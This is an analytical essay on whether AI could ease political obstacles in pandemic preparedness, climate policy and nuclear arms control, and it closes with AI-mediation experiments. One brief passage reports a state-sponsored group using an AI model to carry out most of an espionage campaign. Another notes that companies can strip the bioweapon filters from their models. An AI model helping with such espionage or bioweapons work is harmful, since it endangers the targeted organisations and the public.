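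AI could be misused quickly even if it changes the economy slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs gradually but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Replying to him on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", which can include retraining staff and satisfying regulators. Jones adds that weak links make attacks worse, since breaking one can stop the whole chain. In a slow-change future, the danger could therefore grow as quickly as new AI is developed, faster than institutions adopt protections against it.

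Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what AI companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would help for only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones, and that enforcing them for longer would give governments more and more control over research. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. To protect against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for ways around these checks.

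These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the internet, which has also made information about bioweapons easier to find. An attacker still needs materials and equipment, wherever the instructions come from. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and say it would be good if worry about AI led governments to spend more.

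But their own theory makes resilience harder than it sounds, because it depends on legislatures, agencies and hospitals, the kind of institutions they expect to adapt slowly. They also admit that the American government is bad at this sort of work. A few months' delay may be enough to fix a flaw in a browser, but not to license a vaccine factory. This is a good reason to start building the slow defences now, and to keep some restrictions on the most dangerous models while those defences are being built.

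## Why known remedies for pandemics and climate change go unused

Governments could start work on slow-to-build defences before AI improves any further, but they have a long record of leaving known remedies unused. Some people conclude that even excellent AI would leave much of the danger from pandemics and climate change in place. They argue that advice changes outcomes only where people lack knowledge, and that the main obstacles here are political: conflicting interests and a lack of agreement, trust or enforcement.

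The firm with a dangerous activity in the earlier example bought a safety measure only if the measure cut its own expected losses by more than it cost. A perfect adviser, one that never lies and knows everything that public evidence and its client's own files can reveal, could correct the firm's beliefs about those losses and costs but couldn't change the losses and costs themselves. It would therefore change the firm's decision only if the firm had been wrong about whether the measure would save more than it cost. Because it only advises, it also couldn't read a rival's secrets or cast a vote.

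### Six obstacles, and what advice can do about them

The most obvious obstacle is a conflict of interests. If the world stops burning oil, Saudi Arabia loses much of its export income, and a better forecast would only make its government more certain of that. If other countries together gain more than the oil exporters lose, they could pay the exporters to agree, and an adviser could work out how much. But the exporters would have to trust them to keep paying.

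Free-riding can stop people from acting even when they all want the same thing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group won't pay for a shared benefit unless somebody forces them or rewards them individually, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they pay. A member with a big enough stake may still pay for all of it alone. Olson also thought small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain, which gives a few oil companies an advantage over millions of voters.

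In a 1995 article, James Fearon, who also doubts that a disarming nuclear strike would work, asked why states fight wars that both would rather avoid. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, the first would win a war with probability *w*, and fighting would cost them *a* and *b*. The first state can expect *w* − *a* from a war and the second 1 − *w* − *b*. Both therefore do better than war if the first state's share is between

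*w* − *a* and *w* + *b*

If *w* is 60% and each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting, both would prefer any share between 50% and 70% to war. Fearon gave two main reasons why states may still fail to agree on one. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and gains by exaggerating that strength, and both may be unable to make binding promises. Climate and health negotiators face similar problems. A government can overstate what emission cuts would cost it in order to get more aid, and a rich country can promise vaccines that its own voters will want when a pandemic comes.

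Vetoes make agreement harder still. If 200 governments each had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of one another, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 13%, while a two-thirds majority would be practically certain. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that adding a player whose consent is necessary never makes change easier.

Short time horizons affect voters as well as ministers. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage. Federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, according to *Ready When the Big One Comes* (Bechtel and Mannino,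 2021).

Ignorance is partly to blame for this neglect. Bechtel and Mannino surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of prevention than anyone else. But support shifted when people were given different information about the cost and effectiveness of prevention, and by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators also tend to underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. An honest adviser could correct both mistakes. It would have more trouble with impatience, which also predicted opposition to prevention. People who support prevention in a survey also may not vote for the politicians who carry it out.

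| Obstacle | What a perfect adviser could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Find trades that leave both sides better off | Make an exporter want lower demand for oil |
| Free-riding | Show a large country that acting alone would pay | Give a small country a reason to pay for everyone |
| Private information | Estimate what the other side would accept | Make the other side believe its client |
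| No binding promises | Suggest deposits, penalties or smaller steps | Make a future government keep its word |
| Vetoes | Find a route that avoids the vote | Win over a government that would truly lose |
| Short time horizons | Correct voters' and legislators' mistaken beliefs | Make people care more about later decades |

### Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid-19

Governments had plenty of warning before Covid-19. SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS and Ebola had all exposed weak defences. In September 2019, a board of experts set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people.

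In *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the G20 High Level Independent Panel, a group of economic and financial experts, asked governments for at least $15 billion a year in new international money for disease surveillance, national health systems and vaccine supply. It estimated that a major pandemic costs government budgets alone 700 times as much, or about $10.5 trillion. At that ratio, the money pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.14 percentage points. With the extra domestic spending the panel also wanted, the ratio falls to 300 and the required reduction rises to 0.33 points. If such pandemics occur once in fifty years, the whole programme would cover its cost by preventing one in six of them, without counting the value of lives saved.

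Governments created a Pandemic Fund in 2022. By September 2025 it had received $2.25 billion (Johnson Sirleaf and Clark, 2025, *The power to lead for a safer world*), less than a sixth of what the G20 panel wanted for a single year. Other channels provide some money too, but WHO's budget for 2026–2027 is $4.2 billion, down from a proposed $5.3 billion (WHO, 2025, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*). Johnson Sirleaf and Clark attribute the cut partly to the announced American withdrawal.

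In October 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* that the declaration puts the yearly funding gap at $15 billion, the sum the G20 panel had asked for five years before. The American delegate objected to wording on reproductive health, the repeated use of "equity" and references to agreements the United States had not joined, and better epidemiology would not have answered any of these objections.

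Ignorance mattered in 2020, because nobody knew which precautions would work best. The 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had very high death tolls. But lack of knowledge hardly explains the slow delivery of mpox vaccines, which already existed. They took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for Covid vaccines, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). Free-riding and short horizons explain most of the underfunding, and the G20's own panel had already told finance ministers most of what a perfect adviser would tell them.

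### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members began work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after 13 formal rounds of negotiation. Slovakia had insisted on a committee vote the evening before (Medicines Law & Policy, *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). Members voted 124 to 0 in favour, with 11 abstentions. The United States did not take part.

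The agreement is still not in force. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains that countries can sign it only after they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and that 60 of them must then ratify it. The annex has to settle what countries get in return for quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences.

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never have been able to afford. A country has to share a virus at once, but the vaccines arrive months later, when every government with a vaccine factory wants the doses for its own people. Promises to share them are therefore hard to make binding, which is the problem Fearon described. Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers are supposed to offer WHO 20%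 of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but governments can't agree on how to enforce this.

The Africa Group proposes a "federated" system, in which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" system would connect existing laboratories and databases, some with easier access. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, both models include some kind of binding contract but differ over when a user's obligations begin. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries answered that imposing obligations on everyone from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system.

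Both sides have a point, and each understands the other's. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach", while Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries, saw "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. Their eighth round, in September, ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations agreed there was no reason to rush. After the ninth round in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*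 (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target.

A clever adviser might find a better deal. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding a pathogen gives little leverage because companies can often get it elsewhere. He would enforce benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy the finished products, since a company can't avoid that step. Pakistan's delegate, answering a similar point about alternative sources, said that availability somewhere was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries share confidently when they can see what they get in return.

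Love's idea looks like an improvement, but the promise would depend on the governments with the largest markets. During a pandemic, they would have to be willing to block a vaccine their own voters wanted because its maker had sent too few doses abroad. An adviser can't make that threat believable. Contracts signed in advance may work better. Since 2011, WHO has signed such contracts with influenza vaccine makers, many of which promise about a tenth of their pandemic production. There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so it isn't known whether they would deliver.

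### Carbon pricing

In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed charging polluters for the harm they do, and economists have recommended it ever since. If emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50, every firm that can avoid emitting it for less has a reason to do so, and officials don't need to know which firms those are. More than 2,500 economists endorsed market-based climate policies such as carbon taxes in 1997, and more than 3,500 American economists called for a carbon tax in 2019. By 2025, according to the World Bank, carbon prices covered about 28% of the world's emissions. Most of those prices were well below the $50 to $100 a tonne that a commission led by the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz had recommended for 2030.

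Legislators and voters have rejected or repealed carbon prices and related measures for several reasons:

- In 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition was aimed squarely at free-riding.
- Australia introduced a price of A$23 a tonne in 2012. After a change of government, the Senate voted 39–32 to repeal it in 2014.
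- In Washington State, about 57% of voters rejected a carbon fee in 2018, after the oil industry had spent roughly $31 million opposing it.
- Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge in 2025, although the federal government had returned most of the revenue to households.

Telling every Canadian the exact size of their carbon rebate might not have saved the country's carbon tax. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people in Canada and Switzerland greatly underestimated their rebates, but found little evidence that the rebates had increased support for the tax. Many people judged it by their party loyalties or by fuel prices.

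In 1992 the European Commission proposed a carbon and energy tax, but tax laws needed every member state's consent, and Britain was among those opposed. The EU later got around this veto with tradable emission permits, which it could adopt by majority vote. The permit market opened in 2005, and by 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories it covered had fallen by about half, partly because of the price and partly because renewable power had become cheaper. A good adviser could suggest a similar workaround, provided most of the governments involved want to use it.

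### COP31 in November 2026

Members of the UN climate convention never adopted a voting rule for their main decisions, so they work by consensus. Their 2026 annual conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended two days late, on 22 November. It was the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

In that account, a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and backed by Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the final text. More than 130 parties, including the EU, Britain and many small island states, then refused to accept a text without one. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) adds that many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on climate finance, including indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to warming. That target was already a compromise, because governments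 had moved its date from 2030 to 2035 at the previous year's conference, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) instead blame the pact's collapse on the EU's threat to walk out. Citing unnamed sources, they reject the claim that 130 countries wanted a roadmap away from fossil fuels, because blocs with more than 100 developing countries did not support it. Many of those countries would have accepted the weaker text. They also resented the EU's new carbon charge on imports, and one negotiator found it hypocritical that Europeans were still signing gas deals in Africa.

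The two accounts partly concern different things, since a government can object to a text that omits fossil fuels without supporting a particular roadmap. Both come from interested parties, and nobody can check the anonymous sources. But in both accounts, neither side was waiting for more climate science. The exporters were protecting their income, poorer countries wanted money before they took on new duties, and the consensus rule let either group block the text.

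The conference still had some success. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the conference's presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge that electricity will supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. Countries that want to act can therefore do so without the others, but a voluntary pledge doesn't bind countries that don't sign it.

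### How governments saved the ozone layer

Knowledge and technology have sometimes broken such a deadlock. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs.

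Better information clearly helped. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been nearly $1.4 trillion, 65 times the cost. The United States was therefore like the group member Olson described, whose stake is large enough to make paying alone worthwhile.

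Substitutes changed what CFC producers stood to gain from regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop alternatives within several years if regulation created a market. It accepted international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The treaty came before most of the substitutes were on sale, so cheap technology was partly a result of the agreement.

Governments still needed tools that no adviser could have supplied. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made free-riding costly. India and China joined only after a fund was created in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. Eventually every UN member joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

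Fossil fuels are a much harder case, because they supply most of the world's energy and a few governments depend on the income. Even so, the price of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2009 and 2019, and many countries now build them simply to save money. China accounts for 74% of the large-scale solar and wind capacity under construction worldwide, according to the Stimson Center. Saudi Arabia can veto wording on fossil fuels at the UN climate talks in Antalya, but it can't stop other countries from building solar farms.

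### Whether AI could make agreement unnecessary

Solar power suggests the best reply to the pessimists, which is that AI will do much more than give advice. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He also expected it to improve clean energy and carbon removal. He accepted that human institutions would slow AI down at first but thought it would increasingly find ways around them.

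If a remedy becomes cheap enough, each country will use it for its own benefit, and free-riding will stop mattering. If AI helped every region make its own vaccines within weeks of seeing a new virus's genetic sequence, poor countries would depend far less on promises from European manufacturers and have much less reason to quarrel over benefit-sharing. The country that found the virus would still have to publish the sequence promptly, at the risk of travel bans, and somebody would have to pay for factories that stand idle between pandemics.

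A cheap remedy can also create new conflicts. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford alone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem in 2015, because whoever wants the most cooling could impose it on everyone else. A country whose monsoon failed afterwards would probably blame the government that sprayed, and the two would still need an agreement.

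AI might also help governments find better agreements. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a research programme on this in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), imagines AI agents that negotiate on behalf of millions of people who could never all meet. Easier bargaining would help most where a good deal exists but nobody has had time to find it. Trials of AI mediation have so far covered much easier disputes than those between governments.

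Private information would limit even a perfect mediator. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under general conditions, when each side knows only its own valuation, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Suppose a buyer's value and a seller's cost both lie somewhere between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The best possible procedure arranges a sale only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. It captures about 84% of the possible gains, because capturing more would give both sides too much reason to lie. An AI that could inspect each government's files and reveal only the final terms might do better, but both governments would have to give it access.

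AI could also check whether governments keep their promises, for example by finding methane leaks and illegal logging in satellite images. That would help governments that keep their promises only if they can see others doing the same. It would not have helped when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, because everyone already knew that Canadian emissions were far above the target, and the protocol had no penalty strong enough to keep Canada in.

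Amodei doesn't claim that AI will solve political problems. He wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy and peace. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a free-riding problem in his own industry. AI companies can save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and he thinks no single company can solve this by behaving well.

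The claim that AI "cannot remove" political bottlenecks is therefore too strong when the bottleneck is free-riding by large countries, voters' mistaken beliefs about prevention or, in some cases, a veto or a dispute over private information. It is much closer to the truth when a remedy needs the cooperation of a government that would lose by it, or a promise that nobody can enforce. Cheap technology lets willing countries do a great deal about climate change without the unwilling ones. Nuclear disarmament usually needs the rival's consent, because only a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence could neutralise its warheads without it.

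## Nuclear arms control since 2024

The United States, Russia and China hold the three largest nuclear arsenals. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their leaders made two short statements about nuclear danger and allowed the last treaty limiting the two biggest arsenals to expire. Over the same period, the best AI score on FrontierMath rose from about 2% to 94%.

### From a pledge in Lima to a summit in Shenzhen

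In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that nuclear-armed states broadly accept that a person should make the decision, but have not settled which earlier steps also need a person. American policy from 2022 keeps a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which could include interpreting a radar warning. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said only that replacing a human is "currently impractical".

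Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2023, the United States left a sentence about it out of a declaration on military AI because officials from these governments had questioned the sentence. They feared it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

The UN General Assembly passed a broad resolution on military AI in December 2024. In 2025 it adopted its first resolution specifically about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI). Such resolutions are recommendations, so nuclear-armed states can ignore them. Secrecy makes it hard to know what there is to regulate. Analysts assume that AI mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring of nuclear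 forces, rather than with targeting or launch decisions.

The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, arguing that the United States wanted to defeat it strategically, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025). In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. Donald Trump turned him down, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legal limit on either arsenal, as JIIA's *The Future of the Nuclear Order* (2026) notes.

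Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. By December 2026 no negotiations had begun with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026, the third in a row to end without one.

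Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, but not negotiating a treaty, the war in Ukraine or the conflict with Iran. Trump said he and Xi also agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the declaration contained no steps for managing nuclear risks, from AI or anything else.

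The three countries had promised more in January 2022, when they joined Britain and France in using the same sentence about nuclear war and also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Those five countries have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 but have not agreed on any limits on nuclear weapons in them.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment to expert dialogues, with clear directives to start them, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but announced no directives, although China's foreign minister said that officials would stay in contact. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the declaration might become a starting point. But he saw no grounds to expect talks with the United States soon, with or without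 China, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

### The arsenals in 2026

The table gives SIPRI's estimates. Stockpiles are warheads that armed forces could use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Total, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
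| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world's total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 in a year, but only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of these, mostly because SIPRI revised its estimate, and China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outpace dismantlement soon. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

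China's nuclear build-up is more visible in its missiles than in its warheads. It now has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and it is building an early-warning system that might let it launch before enemy warheads land. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. To reach 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year, nearly five times as many as it added in 2025.

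The end of New START matters most for warheads already in storage. By SIPRI's figures, the United States has about 1,325 stored warheads assigned to its long-range missiles, and Russia has about 424. Both countries could load them without building new missiles, though it would take time. The larger American reserve gives Russia a reason to want the old limits kept, and helps explain why some Americans who worry about China's build-up want them gone.

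Outsiders also know less about nuclear arsenals than they did. New START's data exchanges have ended, Britain and France no longer publish the size of their arsenals, and SIPRI now has to estimate deployments that the United States and Russia used to declare.

### What the governments said was in the way

China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The American stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and Russia's is about seven times. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. He called that "a hard thing" to do, although it would still leave the United States with nearly three times as many usable warheads as China. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement for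 the summit omitted China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The omission may signal flexibility, or he may just have left the demand out of a short text.

Other disputes had already stopped bilateral talks. China last held formal arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, and declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The United States also accuses China of resuming nuclear tests. By the end of 2025, relations between the United States and Russia had improved somewhat, but negotiations in any format still looked distant, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security*.

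None of these obstacles was a lack of analysis. Putin's offer to keep New START's limits required no new technology, and Trump could have accepted it with a short statement. This supports the view that better advice does little where interests conflict. A president who wanted more warheads might have refused the offer whatever his human or AI advisers told him. But this is only one case, the United States changed presidents during those two years, and governments don't always give their real reasons in public.

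A lack of trust and verification also hindered arms control. Without inspectors on site, the United States could count Russian silos from space but could not reliably count the warheads on each missile. A much stronger AI might have helped with verification, or it might have made the talks harder by putting hidden missiles at risk of exposure. We can't tell which from the events of 2024–2026, because no such system existed. AI probably did add some distrust. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

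### What AI could help inspectors check

Satellite images are the easiest place to start. In 2017, Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres. People who reviewed only the places it flagged took 42 minutes and were about as accurate as people who searched all the images by eye, which took 60 hours. Similar software could look for new silos or unusual traffic at a warhead depot. A country can still hide construction under a roof or in a tunnel, and put up decoys.

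AI could also watch places that inspectors already have permission to monitor. Cameras at 100 doors, each taking a picture every ten minutes, would produce about 5.3 million pictures a year, far too many for a small team to review. If software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would have to check about 530 false alarms a year, fewer than two a day. They would also need to test how often the software missed a real removal.

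Checking a warhead without learning its design is harder. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20s but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the two missiles apart by their different warheads. Counting individual warheads would require a more revealing measurement, and no government wants to show a rival how its bombs work.

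In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak (who co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI*) and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this. Inspectors would send neutrons through a warhead and count how many reach each point on a detector. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each point with a count that tops up the expected reading to an agreed total. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner preloads 700. A genuine warhead then gives 1,000 at every point, which reveals nothing about its design. A fake that lets 400 through at that point gives 1,100 there. The inspectors choose at random which preloaded detector goes with which warhead, so an owner who adjusts the preloads to suit a fake is likely to be caught.

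Cryptography could protect lists of warheads as well. A government would hand over an encrypted entry for each warhead's location, and inspectors would choose a few to open and visit. If 5% of the entries were false and inspectors opened 50 at random, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false entry. AI isn't essential to either method, but it could help design the equipment, search its software for hidden flaws, and compare declarations with satellite images and records of plutonium production. Production records set only an upper limit on the number of warheads. North Korea may have produced enough material for at least 90, but SIPRI estimates that it has assembled about 60.

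| What the other side wants to know | Technical problem | What the owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of silos and bases | Searching images; recognising decoys | Very little, unless they are underground or under cover |
| Number of warheads on a missile | Counting without exposing the design | Entry to the base and a look under the nose cone |
| Whether a warhead is real | A test that both sides trust | Bringing the warhead to the test |
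| Whether there are undeclared warheads | Choosing which places to suspect | Visits to those places at short notice |

Better technology can't force anyone to grant the access listed in the last column, and access doesn't always last once granted. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency lost its continuous monitoring there. Still, governments sometimes refuse access because they fear what inspectors might learn, and a test that reveals less makes it easier for them to agree. Such a test would help least with China if China depends on keeping its warheads' locations secret, because a visit reveals a location even when the test itself reveals nothing.

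### Whether to limit military AI itself

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, want AI researchers to help design limits on military AI, as physicists once did for nuclear weapons. One proposal is to cap the computing power armed forces can use to develop AI and measure it with tamper-resistant equipment. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. They also suggest that each country should insist that its rivals keep people in charge of their weapons, because human commanders may be less dangerous adversaries than machines.

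Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that formal limits on AI would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but no test can yet establish that an AI model won't do something catastrophic. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate after half a century, partly because the same laboratories do peaceful and military research. Software is even easier to hide and reuse. They accept that the time for formal limits may not have come, and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which governments tell each other more about what they are doing without agreeing to any cap.

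Su and colleagues prefer smaller steps. Nuclear-armed states could discuss which features of AI they find destabilising, review their own command systems for AI failures, and set stricter testing standards for any AI near nuclear weapons. They could promise never to put nuclear warheads on drones or use drones against nuclear forces. They could also agree on procedures for dangerous encounters, as the Americans and Soviets did for their navies in 1972. The Arms Control Association would add automated "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use, regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits.

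Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that AI arms control agreements would mainly help China. They expect American courts and companies to obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party evades it, and they think China wants limits because it is behind. They also call it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins in one day, and an inspector would see no difference. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish, and Soviet violations of later treaties.

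They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing and expert staff, while advancing as fast as possible themselves. But by their own account, the present controls have serious gaps. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. They expect the advantage to last five to ten years at best. Their plan also does not address accidents, and a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind may be tempted to sabotage data centres, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

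Both sides of this dispute agree that nobody can yet verify a limit on what AI models can do. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore convincing about caps on computing power or ability, where secret cheating could bring a large advantage, but much less convincing about limits on conduct. A government that keeps people in charge of its own launch decisions lowers the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake, even if its rival cheats. It might still automate those decisions in secret if it feared losing its missiles before anyone could decide, so a pledge to keep people in charge will be more reliable between countries whose weapons are hard to destroy.

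A ban on drone attacks against nuclear forces would be easy to monitor, because the victim would notice, but harder to negotiate. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia also uses such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine has no reason to spare them while the war continues.

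## Experiments with AI as adviser, forecaster and mediator

Researchers have tested AI on disagreements smaller than those over nuclear treaties, mostly among paid volunteers. They cannot run controlled experiments on the treaties themselves, because there are too few and no government would let chance decide how one is handled. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether AI could help overcome the political obstacles that have held up arms control, the Pandemic Agreement and the climate talks.

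### Finding common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the top statements. Members then criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

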